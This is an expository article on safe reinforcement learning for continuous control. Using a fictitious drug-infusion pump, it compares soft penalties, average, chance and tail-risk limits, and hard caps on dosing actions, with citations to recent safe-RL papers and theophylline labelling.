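# Hard limits and soft penalties on continuous control actions, with drug dosing as the main case

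## Continuous control, learned policies and a dosing example

Continuous control is the task of repeatedly setting a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as the torque on a robot's joint, the angle of an aircraft's elevator, the flow of coolant through a plant, or the rate at which a pump delivers a drug into a vein. The number the controller outputs at each step is its action. A controller with discrete actions instead picks from a short list, such as "left" or "right", an example from *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* in the documentation for the software library Stable-Baselines3. The difference matters for safety because someone can read through a list of doses and remove the dangerous ones, but with a range, someone has to decide where to set the upper limit.

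A controller that learns its behaviour from data can learn to take excessive actions that nobody intended. Designers have two main ways to prevent this. A soft penalty lowers the controller's reward, the score it learns to maximise, when it takes an excessive action during training, but other rewards can outweigh the penalty. A hard cap is an upper limit that no executed action can exceed, whatever the controller proposes. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the medical case as dose_t ≤ d_max, which limits the dose at every step t. A guarantee is a statement that a limit holds in every run, given stated assumptions. Other kinds of limit, such as a ceiling on average harm, differ in what they ensure.

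### An infusion set once an hour

The running example is a pump that infuses a drug into a vein. Once an hour the controller sets the infusion rate u, in milligrams per hour (mg/h), and the pump holds that rate until the next decision. The drug, the patients and all the numbers that describe them are fictitious.

What matters medically is C, the drug's level in the blood in milligrams per litre (mg/L). It changes according to

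dC/dt = u/V − kC

The term u/V represents the drug the pump adds. V is the volume, in litres, through which the drug spreads, so a larger V makes the same amount of drug more dilute. The term kC represents the drug the body removes, where k is the hourly rate of removal as a fraction of the drug present. The first patient has V = 20 L and k = 0.1 per hour. The target level is 6 mg/L, and the drug becomes toxic at 10 mg/L.

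If u stays constant, the level climbs until the body removes drug as fast as the pump adds it. At that point dC/dt is zero, so u/V = kC, and the level has settled at

C = u/(kV)

For the first patient, kV is 2 litres per hour, so the drug concentration settles at 6 mg/L, the target, when the rate is 12 mg/h, and at 10 mg/L, the toxic level, when the rate is 20 mg/h. Pharmacologists call kV the clearance, and it is a standard result that the settled concentration equals the infusion rate divided by the clearance. *A method to determine pharmacokinetic parameters based on andante constant-rate intravenous infusion* uses this relation to calculate clearance from a known rate and settled concentration, and *Melatonin beyond chronobiology* uses it to calculate the rate needed to reach a desired concentration.

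If there is no drug in the body at the start, the level rises to (u/kV)(1 − e^(−kt)) after t hours, so the first patient on 12 mg/h has about 3 mg/L after seven hours and 5.7 mg/L after thirty.

The second patient clears the drug slowly, with k = 0.05 per hour and V = 16 L. At the same 12 mg/h, the concentration settles at 15 mg/L, 50% above the toxic level.

| | First patient | Second patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
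| Volume V | 20 L | 16 L |
| Removal rate k | 0.1 per hour | 0.05 per hour |
| Clearance kV | 2 L per hour | 0.8 L per hour |
| Level after 5 hours at 12 mg/h | 2.4 mg/L | 3.3 mg/L |
| Settled level at 12 mg/h | 6 mg/L | 15 mg/L |

For the first several hours, the two patients' drug levels look similar. The second patient's level then passes the target after about 10 hours and the toxic level after about 22. At that point, the most the controller can do is set the rate to zero, because a pump cannot remove drug. The level then takes another 10 hours to fall to 6 mg/L.

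Theophylline, which opens the airways of people with asthma and other lung diseases, shows this kind of spread. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) package insert *Theophylline in 5% Dextrose Injections USP*, a steady infusion of 0.4 mg per kilogram of body weight per hour brings the level in non-smoking adults to 10 mg/L on average, with a range of 7 to 26. The formula above gives the same average, since otherwise healthy asthmatic adults clear about 0.039 litres per kilogram per hour, and 0.4 divided by 0.039 is roughly 10. With the median clearance for patients with cirrhosis, the level would settle at about 21 mg/L at the same infusion rate. Adverse reactions become more frequent and more severe above 20 mg/L. FDA therefore lists half the usual starting rate for patients with liver dysfunction or a failing heart, and caps that rate at 17 mg/h unless staff can measure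 the level every 24 hours.

Slow clearers are hard to identify beforehand because age, sex and body weight do not predict how a given person will clear theophylline. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* reports that the dose needed varies fourfold among otherwise similar patients. The invented drug is also easier to dose than theophylline because doubling u always doubles its settled level. The liver has a limited capacity to break down theophylline, so increasing the dose can raise the level more than proportionally.

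### How training produces a policy

A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to an action. People can write one by hand, and Pfizer provides something close to one for adults on theophylline. At a measured level of 20 to 24.9 mg/L, clinicians cut the infusion rate by a quarter. At 25 to 30 mg/L, they stop the infusion for 24 hours and resume at a rate at least a quarter lower. Above 30 mg/L, they stop the infusion and treat the patient for overdose. Reinforcement learning methods instead learn the policy from experience.

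The controller gains experience in a loop, as Bista (2026) describes in *Reinforcement Learning*. It observes a state, which is information about the current situation, and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the immediate consequence, and enters a new state. In the infusion example, the state could be the latest measured level and the rates given so far, and the action is u. A simple reward is −(C − 6)², which is zero at the target and falls as the level moves away in either direction.

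That reward mistakenly gives the same score, −16, to the toxic level of 10 mg/L and to 2 mg/L, where the patient is merely undertreated. Training on it would penalize the two outcomes equally.

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the discounted return, the sum of all rewards from now on with later ones counting for less:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets γ = 1 − 1/T as an expected run of about T more steps for the controller. With hourly decisions, a γ of 0.99 corresponds to about 100 hours, or four days.

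Whether an infusion rate is safe depends as much on the state, here the drug level already in the body, as on the horizon. Suppose the first patient starts with no drug in the body. One hour at 126 mg/h, more than ten times the steady rate, raises the level to 6 mg/L. A second hour at the same rate raises it to 11.4 mg/L, past the toxic level. To raise the level quickly, doctors usually start theophylline treatment with a loading dose of 4.6 mg per kilogram over half an hour, then switch to the slow infusion.

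To choose well, the controller needs an estimate of how much future reward an action will bring in a given state. The critic is a learned version of this estimate, which training improves one step at a time. Suppose the controller took action a in state s, received reward r and reached state s′. The critic's estimate for a in s should equal r plus γ times its estimate for the action the policy chooses in s′, so training moves the first estimate towards that sum. Training also adjusts the policy, often called the actor when it is paired with a critic, towards actions with higher estimates. Over many repetitions, the estimates for early actions come to reflect their later consequences, and the policy changes accordingly.

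In *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care*, Romero-Hernández and Camara (2026) trained an actor and critics, with γ at 0.99, to propose continuous hourly doses of opioids, propofol, benzodiazepines and dexmedetomidine. Most earlier work on sedation chose from fixed lists, in one case a list of 14 morphine doses. They trained two policies on different rewards. One reward counted only the patient's reported pain, and the other added a large penalty if the patient died within 30 days of discharge. Both policies were associated with lower pain. But in the test records, patients whose clinicians had dosed more like the pain-only policy died somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.119), while those whose clinicians had dosed more like the other policy died less often (−0.316). These are correlations in past records, and how sick a patient was may account for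 part of them. Still, they illustrate that training optimizes what the reward contains, and neither reward contained a penalty for large doses as such.

This kind of learning depends on trial and error, because the critic's estimates are worthless at first and the controller has to try actions to learn their effects. According to Stable-Baselines3, its algorithms sometimes need millions of interactions to learn anything useful. A million hourly decisions on one patient would take 114 years. Some of the trials would be overdoses, and Bista notes that a medical system cannot test dangerous treatments at random. Developers therefore train controllers in simulation or on records of past treatment. Romero-Hernández and Camara used records of 47,144 intensive care stays.

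A critic trained on records has little evidence about doses that clinicians never gave. If it overestimates the value of a very large dose, training will push the policy towards that dose. To counter this, Romero-Hernández and Camara trained two critics and used the lower of their estimates, and they penalised the policy during training for departing from what clinicians had done. They also deleted recorded doses above the 99th percentile as implausible, which cleans the data but leaves the critic with even less evidence about the largest doses.

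### Actions drawn from a bell curve

With a list of 14 doses, a controller can compare the critic's estimates for each and choose the dose with the highest, but it cannot do that for every number in a range. Murphy describes one alternative, called policy gradient, which adjusts the policy's parameters directly in whatever direction raises the return. The policy then usually outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the controller draws its action at random from that distribution, which provides the trial and error needed for learning.

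The most common distribution is the Gaussian, or bell curve, which needs only a mean and a standard deviation. Most reinforcement-learning algorithms for continuous actions rely on it, according to Stable-Baselines3, with exceptions such as DDPG and TD3, which output a single number. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) describes the Gaussian as convenient for policy gradients but unbounded. However high a limit is set, the Gaussian assigns some probability to rates above it. It has no lower bound either, but that hardly matters here because the pump cannot run backwards.

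Suppose the policy for the first patient has a mean of 12 mg/h and a standard deviation of 3 mg/h. About one draw in 260 then exceeds 20 mg/h, the rate at which the drug concentration would settle at the toxic level. Over 30 days of hourly decisions, the chance of at least one such draw is about 94 percent. Halving the standard deviation cuts the frequency to about one draw in 20 million, and narrowing the distribution further reduces it but never to zero.

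A single draw just over 20 does little harm in this model. One hour at 20 mg/h instead of 12 leaves the first patient's level about 0.4 mg/L higher, and the body clears the excess over the following day. Far larger draws would do real damage, but they are much rarer. Developers can also turn off sampling after training so that the controller always uses the mean, which often works better, according to Stable-Baselines3. But a neural network computes the mean, which can be any size unless the network's design limits it. For the second patient, even an ordinary mean can be too high. A constant 12 mg/h takes that patient past the toxic level before the first day is over.

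## What penalties, average limits and hard caps each promise

Suppose the designers of the pump's controller want to keep the rate at or below 20 mg/h, the rate at which the first patient's drug level would settle at the toxic 10 mg/L. They can train the controller with a penalty on excess, a limit on average excess, a limit on rare excess, or a limit that must hold in every run. A policy can fully satisfy the weaker versions and still give one patient a very large overdose.

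### A fixed price on excess

Say each extra mg/h is worth 1 unit of reward, and above 20 mg/h training subtracts (λ/2)(u − 20)², where λ (lambda) is a weight the designers choose. The reward for a rate above 20 is then

u − (λ/2)(u − 20)²

Raising the rate pays as long as the next mg/h earns more than it costs. The two balance where λ(u − 20) = 1, so the best rate is

u = 20 + 1/λ

With the quadratic penalty, the optimal infusion rate is 22 mg/h at λ = 0.5 and 20.2 mg/h at λ = 5. No finite λ lowers it to 20 mg/h, because just above 20 the penalty is almost flat while each additional mg/h still adds a full unit of reward.

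The overshoot also depends on the critic's estimate of the benefit, which the designers do not choose. If that estimate is b per mg/h, the best rate is 20 + b/λ. A critic trained on past records might overestimate the benefit tenfold at large doses, which would raise the best rate from 20.2 to 22 mg/h.

A linear penalty, λ(u − 20), removes the overshoot if λ is large enough. Above 20 mg/h, each extra mg/h raises the critic's estimate by b and the penalty by λ. If λ is larger than b, the best rate is exactly 20 and the penalty is called exact, but if λ is smaller, the best rate is the most the pump can deliver. The penalty therefore holds the rate at 20 only while λ exceeds the critic's estimated slope in every state the controller meets, including untested ones. Making λ very large can amplify errors in the gradients, the estimated directions of improvement that training follows. *CSPO* (Belouadah,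 Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) points out this problem in P3O, an exact-penalty method that relies on large coefficients.

Designers often penalize the whole quantity instead of only the part above the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, call this fixed weighted-sum penalization and argue that it is often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. In the infusion example, the penalty is c for every mg/h, starting from zero. If each mg/h always adds a benefit of 1, this penalty is useless because the best rate is the pump's maximum when c is below 1 and zero when c is above 1.

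A penalty can keep the dose rate at a limit when the benefit has diminishing returns. For example, if the benefit of a rate of u mg/h is u − u²/80, the next mg/h adds 1 − u/40. At a limit of 20 mg/h that is 0.5, so a penalty of 0.5 per mg/h makes 20 the best rate. A penalty of 0.4 makes the best rate 24 mg/h, and a penalty of 0.6 makes it 16. This problem is convex, which roughly means that moving downhill always leads to the best solution. Ramirez and colleagues prove that in convex problems, with the right penalty coefficient, the constrained optimum is also an optimum of the weighted sum. But the designers would have to know that coefficient, which here equals the slope of the benefit at the limit and differs between patients.

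Neural networks rarely give convex problems. To show what can go wrong, Ramirez and colleagues use the task of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. Take a limit of 0.5. Since cos x falls as x rises, the best permitted x is the largest one, π/6 (about 0.52), where cos x is 0.87. The penalised version minimises

cos x + c sin x

This curve arches upwards between its two ends, so its lowest point is always at an end, and no value of c gives π/6. For c below 1, the lowest point is x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. For c above 1, it is x = 0, which meets the limit but gives none of the available improvement.

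Their critique does not cover classical penalties, which apply only to the violation, and in this example such a penalty does recover the answer. With a penalty of 2 × max(0, sin x − 0.5), the penalized objective reaches its lowest value over the whole range, 0.87, at π/6, compared with 1 at π/2. But a learner that improves by small steps and starts above x = 1.11 moves away from π/6 and ends at π/2. An exact penalty ensures only that the best solution is the right one, and training may not find that solution.

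Coefficients also take a lot of computation to choose. When Ramirez and colleagues replicated an experiment that aimed to keep half of a neural network's parameters, they needed seven full training runs to find a suitable coefficient. A coefficient has no natural unit, and one that suits one task may fail on another. Ramirez and colleagues also object that penalties weaken accountability. Anyone can check whether a pump exceeded 20 mg/h, but lowering λ from 5 to 4 relaxes the requirement while looking like routine tuning.

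Penalties still have advantages. They need no model of how the patient responds, only a quantity that training can calculate, and they fit into standard software as one more term in the reward. They also suit real trade-offs. If a higher dose relieves more pain but causes more drowsiness, there may be no threshold at which drowsiness becomes unacceptable, and a penalty then describes the problem better than a limit would. Ramirez and colleagues accept this and confine their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and keeping a drug below its toxic level is much closer to a requirement than to a preference.

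### A limit on the average

The usual way to state a requirement in reinforcement learning is a constrained Markov decision process. Alongside the reward r, each step has a cost c, here the milligrams delivered above 20 mg/h in that hour. The policy, written π, should

maximise E[Σ γᵗ r_t] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c_t] ≤ d

E is the average over many runs, γ is the discount factor and d is the limit. Unlike a penalty, this expected-cost constraint has an explicit limit in meaningful units, and extra reward cannot justify exceeding d.

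An average limit allows one patient's excess to offset another's caution. Suppose the limit, d, is 5 mg of excess per course of treatment, ignoring discounting. A policy that gives 99 patients no excess and the hundredth 500 mg has an average excess of 5 mg, so it complies. If the 500 mg is given quickly and spreads through a volume of 20 L, it raises that patient's drug level by 25 mg/L, two and a half times the toxic level.

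The best policy under an average limit can still exceed that limit in many individual runs. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a small example in which moving left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while moving right ends the run. If average damage must not exceed 5, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 each time. About one run in six then ends with no damage, a third end with more than 5, and roughly one in 40 ends with 20 or more. If damage must not exceed 5 in any run, the best policy goes left five times and then right, which earns the same average reward.

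Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, found the same pattern in a simulated car that drives to goals past hazards, with a cost budget of 25 per run. One policy, trained with an ordinary average limit, complied with a mean cost of 24.4, but it exceeded the budget in 36% of runs, and the cost in those runs averaged 46. When they penalised only the cost above the budget, the share of runs over budget fell to 9%, and the average reward barely changed, from 34.0 to 33.3.

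A policy can exceed an average limit in some cases and still meet it overall, even when the system's motion isn't random. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) tested average limits on a simulated double pendulum whose only randomness was its starting position. The policies could prioritize the task from some starting positions and safety from others, and still stay within the limit on average. In dosing, the starting position would be the patient, so a policy could systematically overdose one kind of patient and stay within its average limit by being cautious with the rest.

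Average limits suit quantities that can be pooled, such as total use of a resource, and the mathematics for them is well developed. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a linear program finds the optimal policy when the model is known and the number of states is moderate. Larger problems usually need a Lagrangian method.

### How training adjusts the price

A Lagrangian method turns the constraint back into a penalty and adjusts the price as training proceeds. The price λ, now called a Lagrange multiplier, usually starts at zero. In each round, training runs the current policy many times and measures its average cost J_c. It then changes the multiplier:

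λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d))

The step size α sets how fast λ moves. λ rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never below zero. Training then improves the policy on the reward r − λc before the next update to λ.

A policy can exceed the limit during training, as a simple example shows. Suppose the limit is 5 mg of excess per course, α is 0.01 and the policy starts with an average excess of 45 mg. Each milligram of excess adds 1 to the reward and incurs a penalty of λ, and each policy update changes the average excess by 20 × (1 − λ) mg.

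| Round | Measured excess | λ after its update | Excess after the policy update |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 mg | 0.40 | 57 mg |
| 2 | 57 mg | 0.92 | 58.6 mg |
| 3 | 58.6 mg | 1.46 | 49.5 mg |
| 4 | 49.5 mg | 1.90 | 31.5 mg |
| 5 | 31.5 mg | 2.17 | 8.2 mg |
| 6 | 8.2 mg | 2.20 | 0 mg |

The excess grows for two rounds after the multiplier starts to respond, because the penalty is still smaller than the benefit. The excess takes six updates to fall below the limit. By then λ is more than twice what it needs to be, and it falls by only 0.05 a round, so the policy gives no excess for about two dozen rounds. Then λ drops below 1, and the excess grows again, peaking at about 10 mg, twice the limit. At exactly λ = 1, the penalty and the benefit would balance, so nothing would push the excess up or down, and training keeps oscillating around that point.

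Belouadah and colleagues describe this delay as a well-known weakness of Lagrangian methods. They tested a standard Lagrangian method on nine simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. It ended training above the limit on four, sometimes only slightly, with a worst result of 30.5. Their own method adds a correction that acts only during a violation and is gentler where the cost responds steeply to a change in the policy. It finished below 25 on all nine tasks but did not prevent violations during training. On the three tasks for which they broke down recovery times, getting back under the limit took two to seven epochs (rounds of training) on average, depending on the task and how steeply the cost responded.

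Other methods restrict how far each update can move the policy, so that a single update cannot break the limit by much. The best-known of these is Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO). *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) explains that CPO's guarantee is loose when the future matters a lot, because the possible violation grows with 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, this term is 10,000.

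These violations harm nobody if all training takes place in a simulator, but they are overdoses if the controller keeps learning while it treats patients. In either case, the limit applies to an average estimated from a finite number of training runs, so a policy that meets the limit on those runs may exceed it on new patients.

Adjusting the penalty coefficient during optimization does solve some of the problems of fixed penalties. On the cosine task, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tried, provided the multiplier update was damped enough to prevent oscillation. In another experiment, they required a classifier to give one class an average predicted probability of 70%. None of the fixed coefficients they tried met the target, while the Lagrangian method met it with step sizes spanning several orders of magnitude.

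### Limits on rare excess

A chance constraint limits how often something bad happens:

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

Here C is the total cost of a run, ℓ is its limit, and ε is the permitted probability of exceeding that limit. The same form works for a single decision or a day, and the choice of period matters a great deal because a small chance of exceeding the limit in each period adds up over many periods.

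The Gaussian policy with a mean of 12 mg/h and a standard deviation of 3 mg/h exceeds 20 mg/h in about 0.38% of decisions, so it would satisfy a limit of 1% per decision. But with a fresh draw every hour, it exceeds 20 mg/h at least once on 9% of days and in just under half of all weeks. To keep the chance of exceeding 20 mg/h to 1% per day without narrowing the distribution, the designers would have to lower the mean to about 10 mg/h, which leaves the first patient at 5 mg/L, below the target. For 1% per month, they would have to lower it to about 7.4 mg/h.

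A chance constraint on the drug level would describe the danger better than these breaches of the cap, which are not themselves toxic levels. However, calculating the probability of a toxic level requires a model of the patient.

Probabilities are hard to optimise directly in training, so one common approach is to assign a cost of 1 to every violation and limit the average cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a suitable cost can imply the chance constraint but that the two are not equivalent. In the infusion example, if the average number of breaches per week is at most 0.01, the chance of any breach in a week is at most 1%. But a policy that breaches the cap 50 times in one week out of 100, and never otherwise, also meets the 1% chance constraint, even though it averages 0.5 breaches a week. An average limit tight enough to guarantee the chance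 constraint can therefore exclude policies that meet it, while a looser limit can allow policies that violate it. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces the chance constraint with a cumulative-cost constraint that is necessary but not sufficient for safety, then adds a margin that preserves safety up to a chosen time.

Rare events are also hard to learn from. With a violation rate of 2%, a batch of 100 runs contains about two violations, so the estimated rate varies a lot between batches. Tangri and Calliess set a 2% limit on three simulated tasks and trained each method 30 times per task. CPO, which counted violations, finished with violation rates of 3% to 6%. Their method, Canary, finished with rates between 0.2% and 1.6%, and 82 of its 90 training runs met the limit.

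Canary uses Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the chance of a large value when only the mean and the standard deviation σ are known:

P(C ≥ mean + x) ≤ σ²/(σ² + x²)

For a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, this bound puts the chance of reaching 20 at no more than 12.3%, compared with 0.38% if the distribution is Gaussian. To guarantee a chance of at most 2%, the limit has to be seven standard deviations above the mean. That caution lowered the reward. On one task, a walking robot with a battery budget, Canary got a reward of 81 and CPO got 203, though CPO broke the 2% limit.

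Tangri and Calliess had reason not to assume that total costs follow a bell curve. The assumption would have led them to underestimate the violation rate by a factor of about 30,000 on one task and two million on another. The hourly draws from a Gaussian policy follow a bell curve by design, but patients' outcomes over a whole course of treatment may not.

A chance constraint places no limit on how bad the exceptions are. The policy that gives 500 mg of excess to one patient in 100 satisfies a 1% limit, and so would one that gives that patient 5,000 mg. The conditional value at risk, or CVaR, addresses this by limiting the average cost in the worst share ε of runs:

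CVaR_ε(C) = min over η of { η + (1/ε) E[max(0, C − η)] }

The best η in this formula is the cost that only a share ε of runs exceed, and the second term adds the average amount by which those runs exceed it. The worst 5% of the 100 patients are the one with 500 mg and four with none, so the tail average is 100 mg, and a 5 mg limit on it rules this policy out. Any policy that keeps its CVaR below ℓ also exceeds ℓ with probability at most ε, so a limit on the tail average is stricter than a limit on that probability.

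A limit on average excess can still let one patient exceed it if others stay below it. The table shows four ways of applying a 5 mg limit on excess per course, with the largest excess that one patient in 1,000 could receive under each if the others received none.

| Limit | Condition | Largest excess for one patient in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average | mean excess ≤ 5 mg | 5,000 mg |
| Chance | P(excess > 5 mg) ≤ 1% | no maximum |
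| Tail average | mean of the worst 5% ≤ 5 mg | 250 mg |
| Every run | excess ≤ 5 mg | 5 mg |

An average limit restricts the frequency and size of violations together, whereas a chance constraint restricts only their frequency, so a chance constraint is not always stricter. Under the tail average, a 250 mg dose would still raise one patient's level by 12.5 mg/L. Tail averages are also hard to estimate because they depend on the few worst runs. Sootla and colleagues tried a CVaR limit on the worst 1% of runs to approximate a limit on every run, but a significant number of runs still broke the per-run limit.

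### A limit that holds in every run

The strongest condition in the ladder has probability one. For a total over a run, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

P(Σ γᵗ c_t ≤ ξ) = 1

where ξ is the limit. There is no average over patients here, so one patient's caution cannot pay for another's excess. Mathematicians say that such a condition holds almost surely, which means that all the exceptions together have probability zero. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes limits on a run's total cost, on the states the system enters and on each single step, and requires all of them to hold during training as well. For the pump, the single-step version is u_t ≤ 20 at every hour t. A Gaussian policy, being unbounded, cannot satisfy it unless something else bounds the action.

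To respect a limit on a total, the controller has to know how much of it is left. An hour at 23 mg/h uses 3 mg of a 5 mg allowance, and the right decision in the next hour depends on that. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget z to the state. Without discounting, it starts at z = d and each step's cost reduces it:

z_{t+1} = z_t − c_t

They also change what training minimises. The cost of each step is the ordinary task cost while z is zero or more, and infinite once z is negative. If a policy has any chance of making z negative, its average cost is therefore infinite. This is essentially the proof that an optimal policy with finite cost satisfies the limit almost surely, meaning with probability one.

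Training can't use an infinite penalty, so in practice a large number n replaces it, and the theorem no longer applies exactly. If a policy that risks going over budget gains 1 unit of total reward, and the penalty for going over is n, the risk is worth taking whenever its probability is below 1/n. This threshold is 0.5% for n = 200 and 0.01% for n = 10,000. Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over budget, but that the number rose again at 10,000 and 100,000. The differences were not large, and they attribute the rise to numerical problems, since ordinary task costs were between 0 and 1.

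On a pendulum task, none of the method's test runs exceeded the budget, whereas some runs of the Lagrangian methods and CPO did. On a more complicated navigation task, a few of the method's runs went over. Each policy was tested on 100 runs, and one with no violations could still have a true violation rate of about 3%. The experiments are therefore consistent with the theorem but cannot show that the trained networks comply with probability one. The method also does not address violations during training. A follow-up, *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022), schedules the budget during training to make them rarer.

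Putting the budget in the state also makes the limit adjustable. Moghimi and Ávila Pires start training runs with different budgets, so users can choose a budget later without retraining. They constrain the average cost above the budget, which connects average limits to limits on every run. This excess cannot be negative, so if its average were exactly zero, the probability of a run going over budget would be zero. They allow a small tolerance because zero is hard to train towards. When they trained for a budget of 25 alone, replacing an ordinary average limit with this constraint cut the share of runs over budget from 33% to 0.7%, but also lowered the reward from 36.8 to 30.1.

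*The Weakest Link* (Zimmer, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an infinite penalty to small language models that learn to reason by imitating larger ones. The paper reports that a small model can make up for one bad step with many safe, predictable words. An average limit on an infusion has the same weakness, since a limit of 20 mg/h over a day permits 480 mg in one hour if the pump gives nothing in the other 23. The paper instead limits the running average at every point in the sequence, so that later caution cannot make up for an early excess. Under this constraint, a controller could give no more than 20 mg in the first hour. It could still give 480 mg in the last hour if it had given nothing before, so the constraint suits reasoning better than dosing.

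Zimmer and colleagues prove that no constant penalty matches their worst-case constraint for every combination of rewards and costs. Their guarantee that violations have probability zero holds only as the penalty goes to infinity. In training, where the penalty is finite, violations became much less frequent.

For an overdose, the largest single value in a run may matter more than the total. An important justification for Lagrangian methods is that, for ordinary average limits and under mild conditions, the best reward the constraint allows equals the value given by the best multiplier λ. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the two can differ when the limit is on the peak, even in a problem with only two states. Adjusting λ may therefore never lead to the best permitted policy.

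The replacement method drops the multiplier. Training compares the reward objective, divided by a large number β, with the peak's excess over its limit, and works on whichever is larger. If β is at least 1/((1 − γ)ε), the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, β must be at least 1,000. This result applies to the best solution, which a neural network may not reach. The method also estimates an expected peak, which equals the true peak only when the system is deterministic, and patients do not respond deterministically.

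*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes related work on limits that must hold at every step almost surely, including results on how hard it is to compute good policies under them. Much of the difficulty comes from limiting consequences that the controller only partly determines, such as a drug level or a future total. The controller sets the infusion rate directly, so the rate is easier to limit. If the pump replaces every proposed rate u with the smaller of u and 20 mg/h, no executed rate exceeds 20 mg/h, assuming the pump works. This holds from the first decision of training, for any critic and any λ. But 20 mg/h is not safe for every patient, since the second patient's drug level would settle at 25 mg/L at that rate.

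## Why irreversible harm calls for a guarantee

A penalty might be enough protection if the worst an overdose could do was make a patient drowsy for an afternoon, because the controller could learn from the mistake and make up for it with better dosing later. It can't do that when the harm is irreversible, such as death or permanent organ damage.

### How discounting undervalues death

Suppose a safe policy for the infusion pump earns a reward of 1 every hour. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 per hour, its discounted return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A more aggressive policy earns 1.1 an hour but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the patient each hour, after which there is no more reward. Its return is

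1.1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.999) = 100.1

Training would therefore select the aggressive policy. Yet under that policy, a patient's chance of surviving 1,000 hours (about six weeks) is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%.

The discount factor causes this because it acts as a probability of "staying alive", as *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) puts it. At 0.99, the controller plans for a run of only about 100 hours. The extra 0.1% hourly risk shortens that to 91 hours, which a 10% higher reward offsets. Without discounting, the safe policy would have the higher expected total reward over any course longer than about eight days.

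Raising γ helps only up to a point. If the aggressive policy earns b more per hour and has an hourly risk of death q, training prefers it whenever

b > γq/(1 − γ)

For b = 0.1, setting γ to 0.99 allows hourly risks up to about 1 in 1,000, and setting it to 0.999 allows risks up to about 1 in 10,000. At an hourly risk of 1 in 10,000, nearly 10% of patients would still die within 1,000 hours.

Designers could also subtract a penalty when a patient dies. In the first example, any penalty over 1 unit of reward is enough to reverse the preference, and *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that a large enough finite penalty can make the best policy safe. But the size needed varies widely. The penalty would have to exceed 401 if the aggressive policy earned 1.5 an hour, and 9,901 if it earned 1.1 with an hourly risk of death of 1 in 100,000. Discounting also shrinks a penalty that arrives 30 days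 after the harmful dose by a factor of about 1,400. Designers would have to allow for reward, risk and delay in advance, and the critic would have to estimate small probabilities of death from data that contain few deaths.

The usual discounted objective weights each catastrophic event by its probability, so modest gains elsewhere can outweigh a rare catastrophe. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) says that this objective "ignores low probability catastrophic events", though strictly speaking it does count them.

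An average over many patients can also look good when most individual courses go badly. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023) illustrates this with a coin toss in which heads adds 50% to a player's money and tails removes 40%. The average grows by 5% per toss, yet all ten simulated players had almost nothing after 1,000 tosses. One head and one tail multiply a player's money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the typical player loses, while a few very lucky players pull up the average. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a robot that will almost surely be destroyed eventually if it takes a direct but risky route on every trip, after which it collects no more reward.

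### Learning when a mistake is final

Even the right objective does not make trial and error safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. A learner has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand. No algorithm can do better than guess, because the only way to find out which action is which is to take one, and that choice is irreversible.

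Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. A hard cap assumes that designers already know which doses are dangerous. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume instead that the learner always has a safe fallback. In each round, the learner sees a new case and either commits to a policy it already has or abstains and receives a reward of zero. For the pump, abstaining could mean keeping to a rate that doctors know is safe for the patient.

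Committing earns a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well on familiar cases, and the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases. Liaw and Plaut measure performance by regret, the gap between the learner's total reward and the best possible total. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

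The paper's first theorem shows why a learner can't start by just trying things. Suppose committing earns 1 minus L times the case's distance from familiar ones, and very distant cases are common enough that the average distance is infinite. Abstaining would earn zero, so committing in the first round loses at least L times the distance, minus 1, and the average loss is also infinite. Standard algorithms that begin by trying every action once run this risk. An infinite average distance is unrealistic for patients, whose weights and blood values have limits, but a finite loss can still be too large to recover in later rounds.

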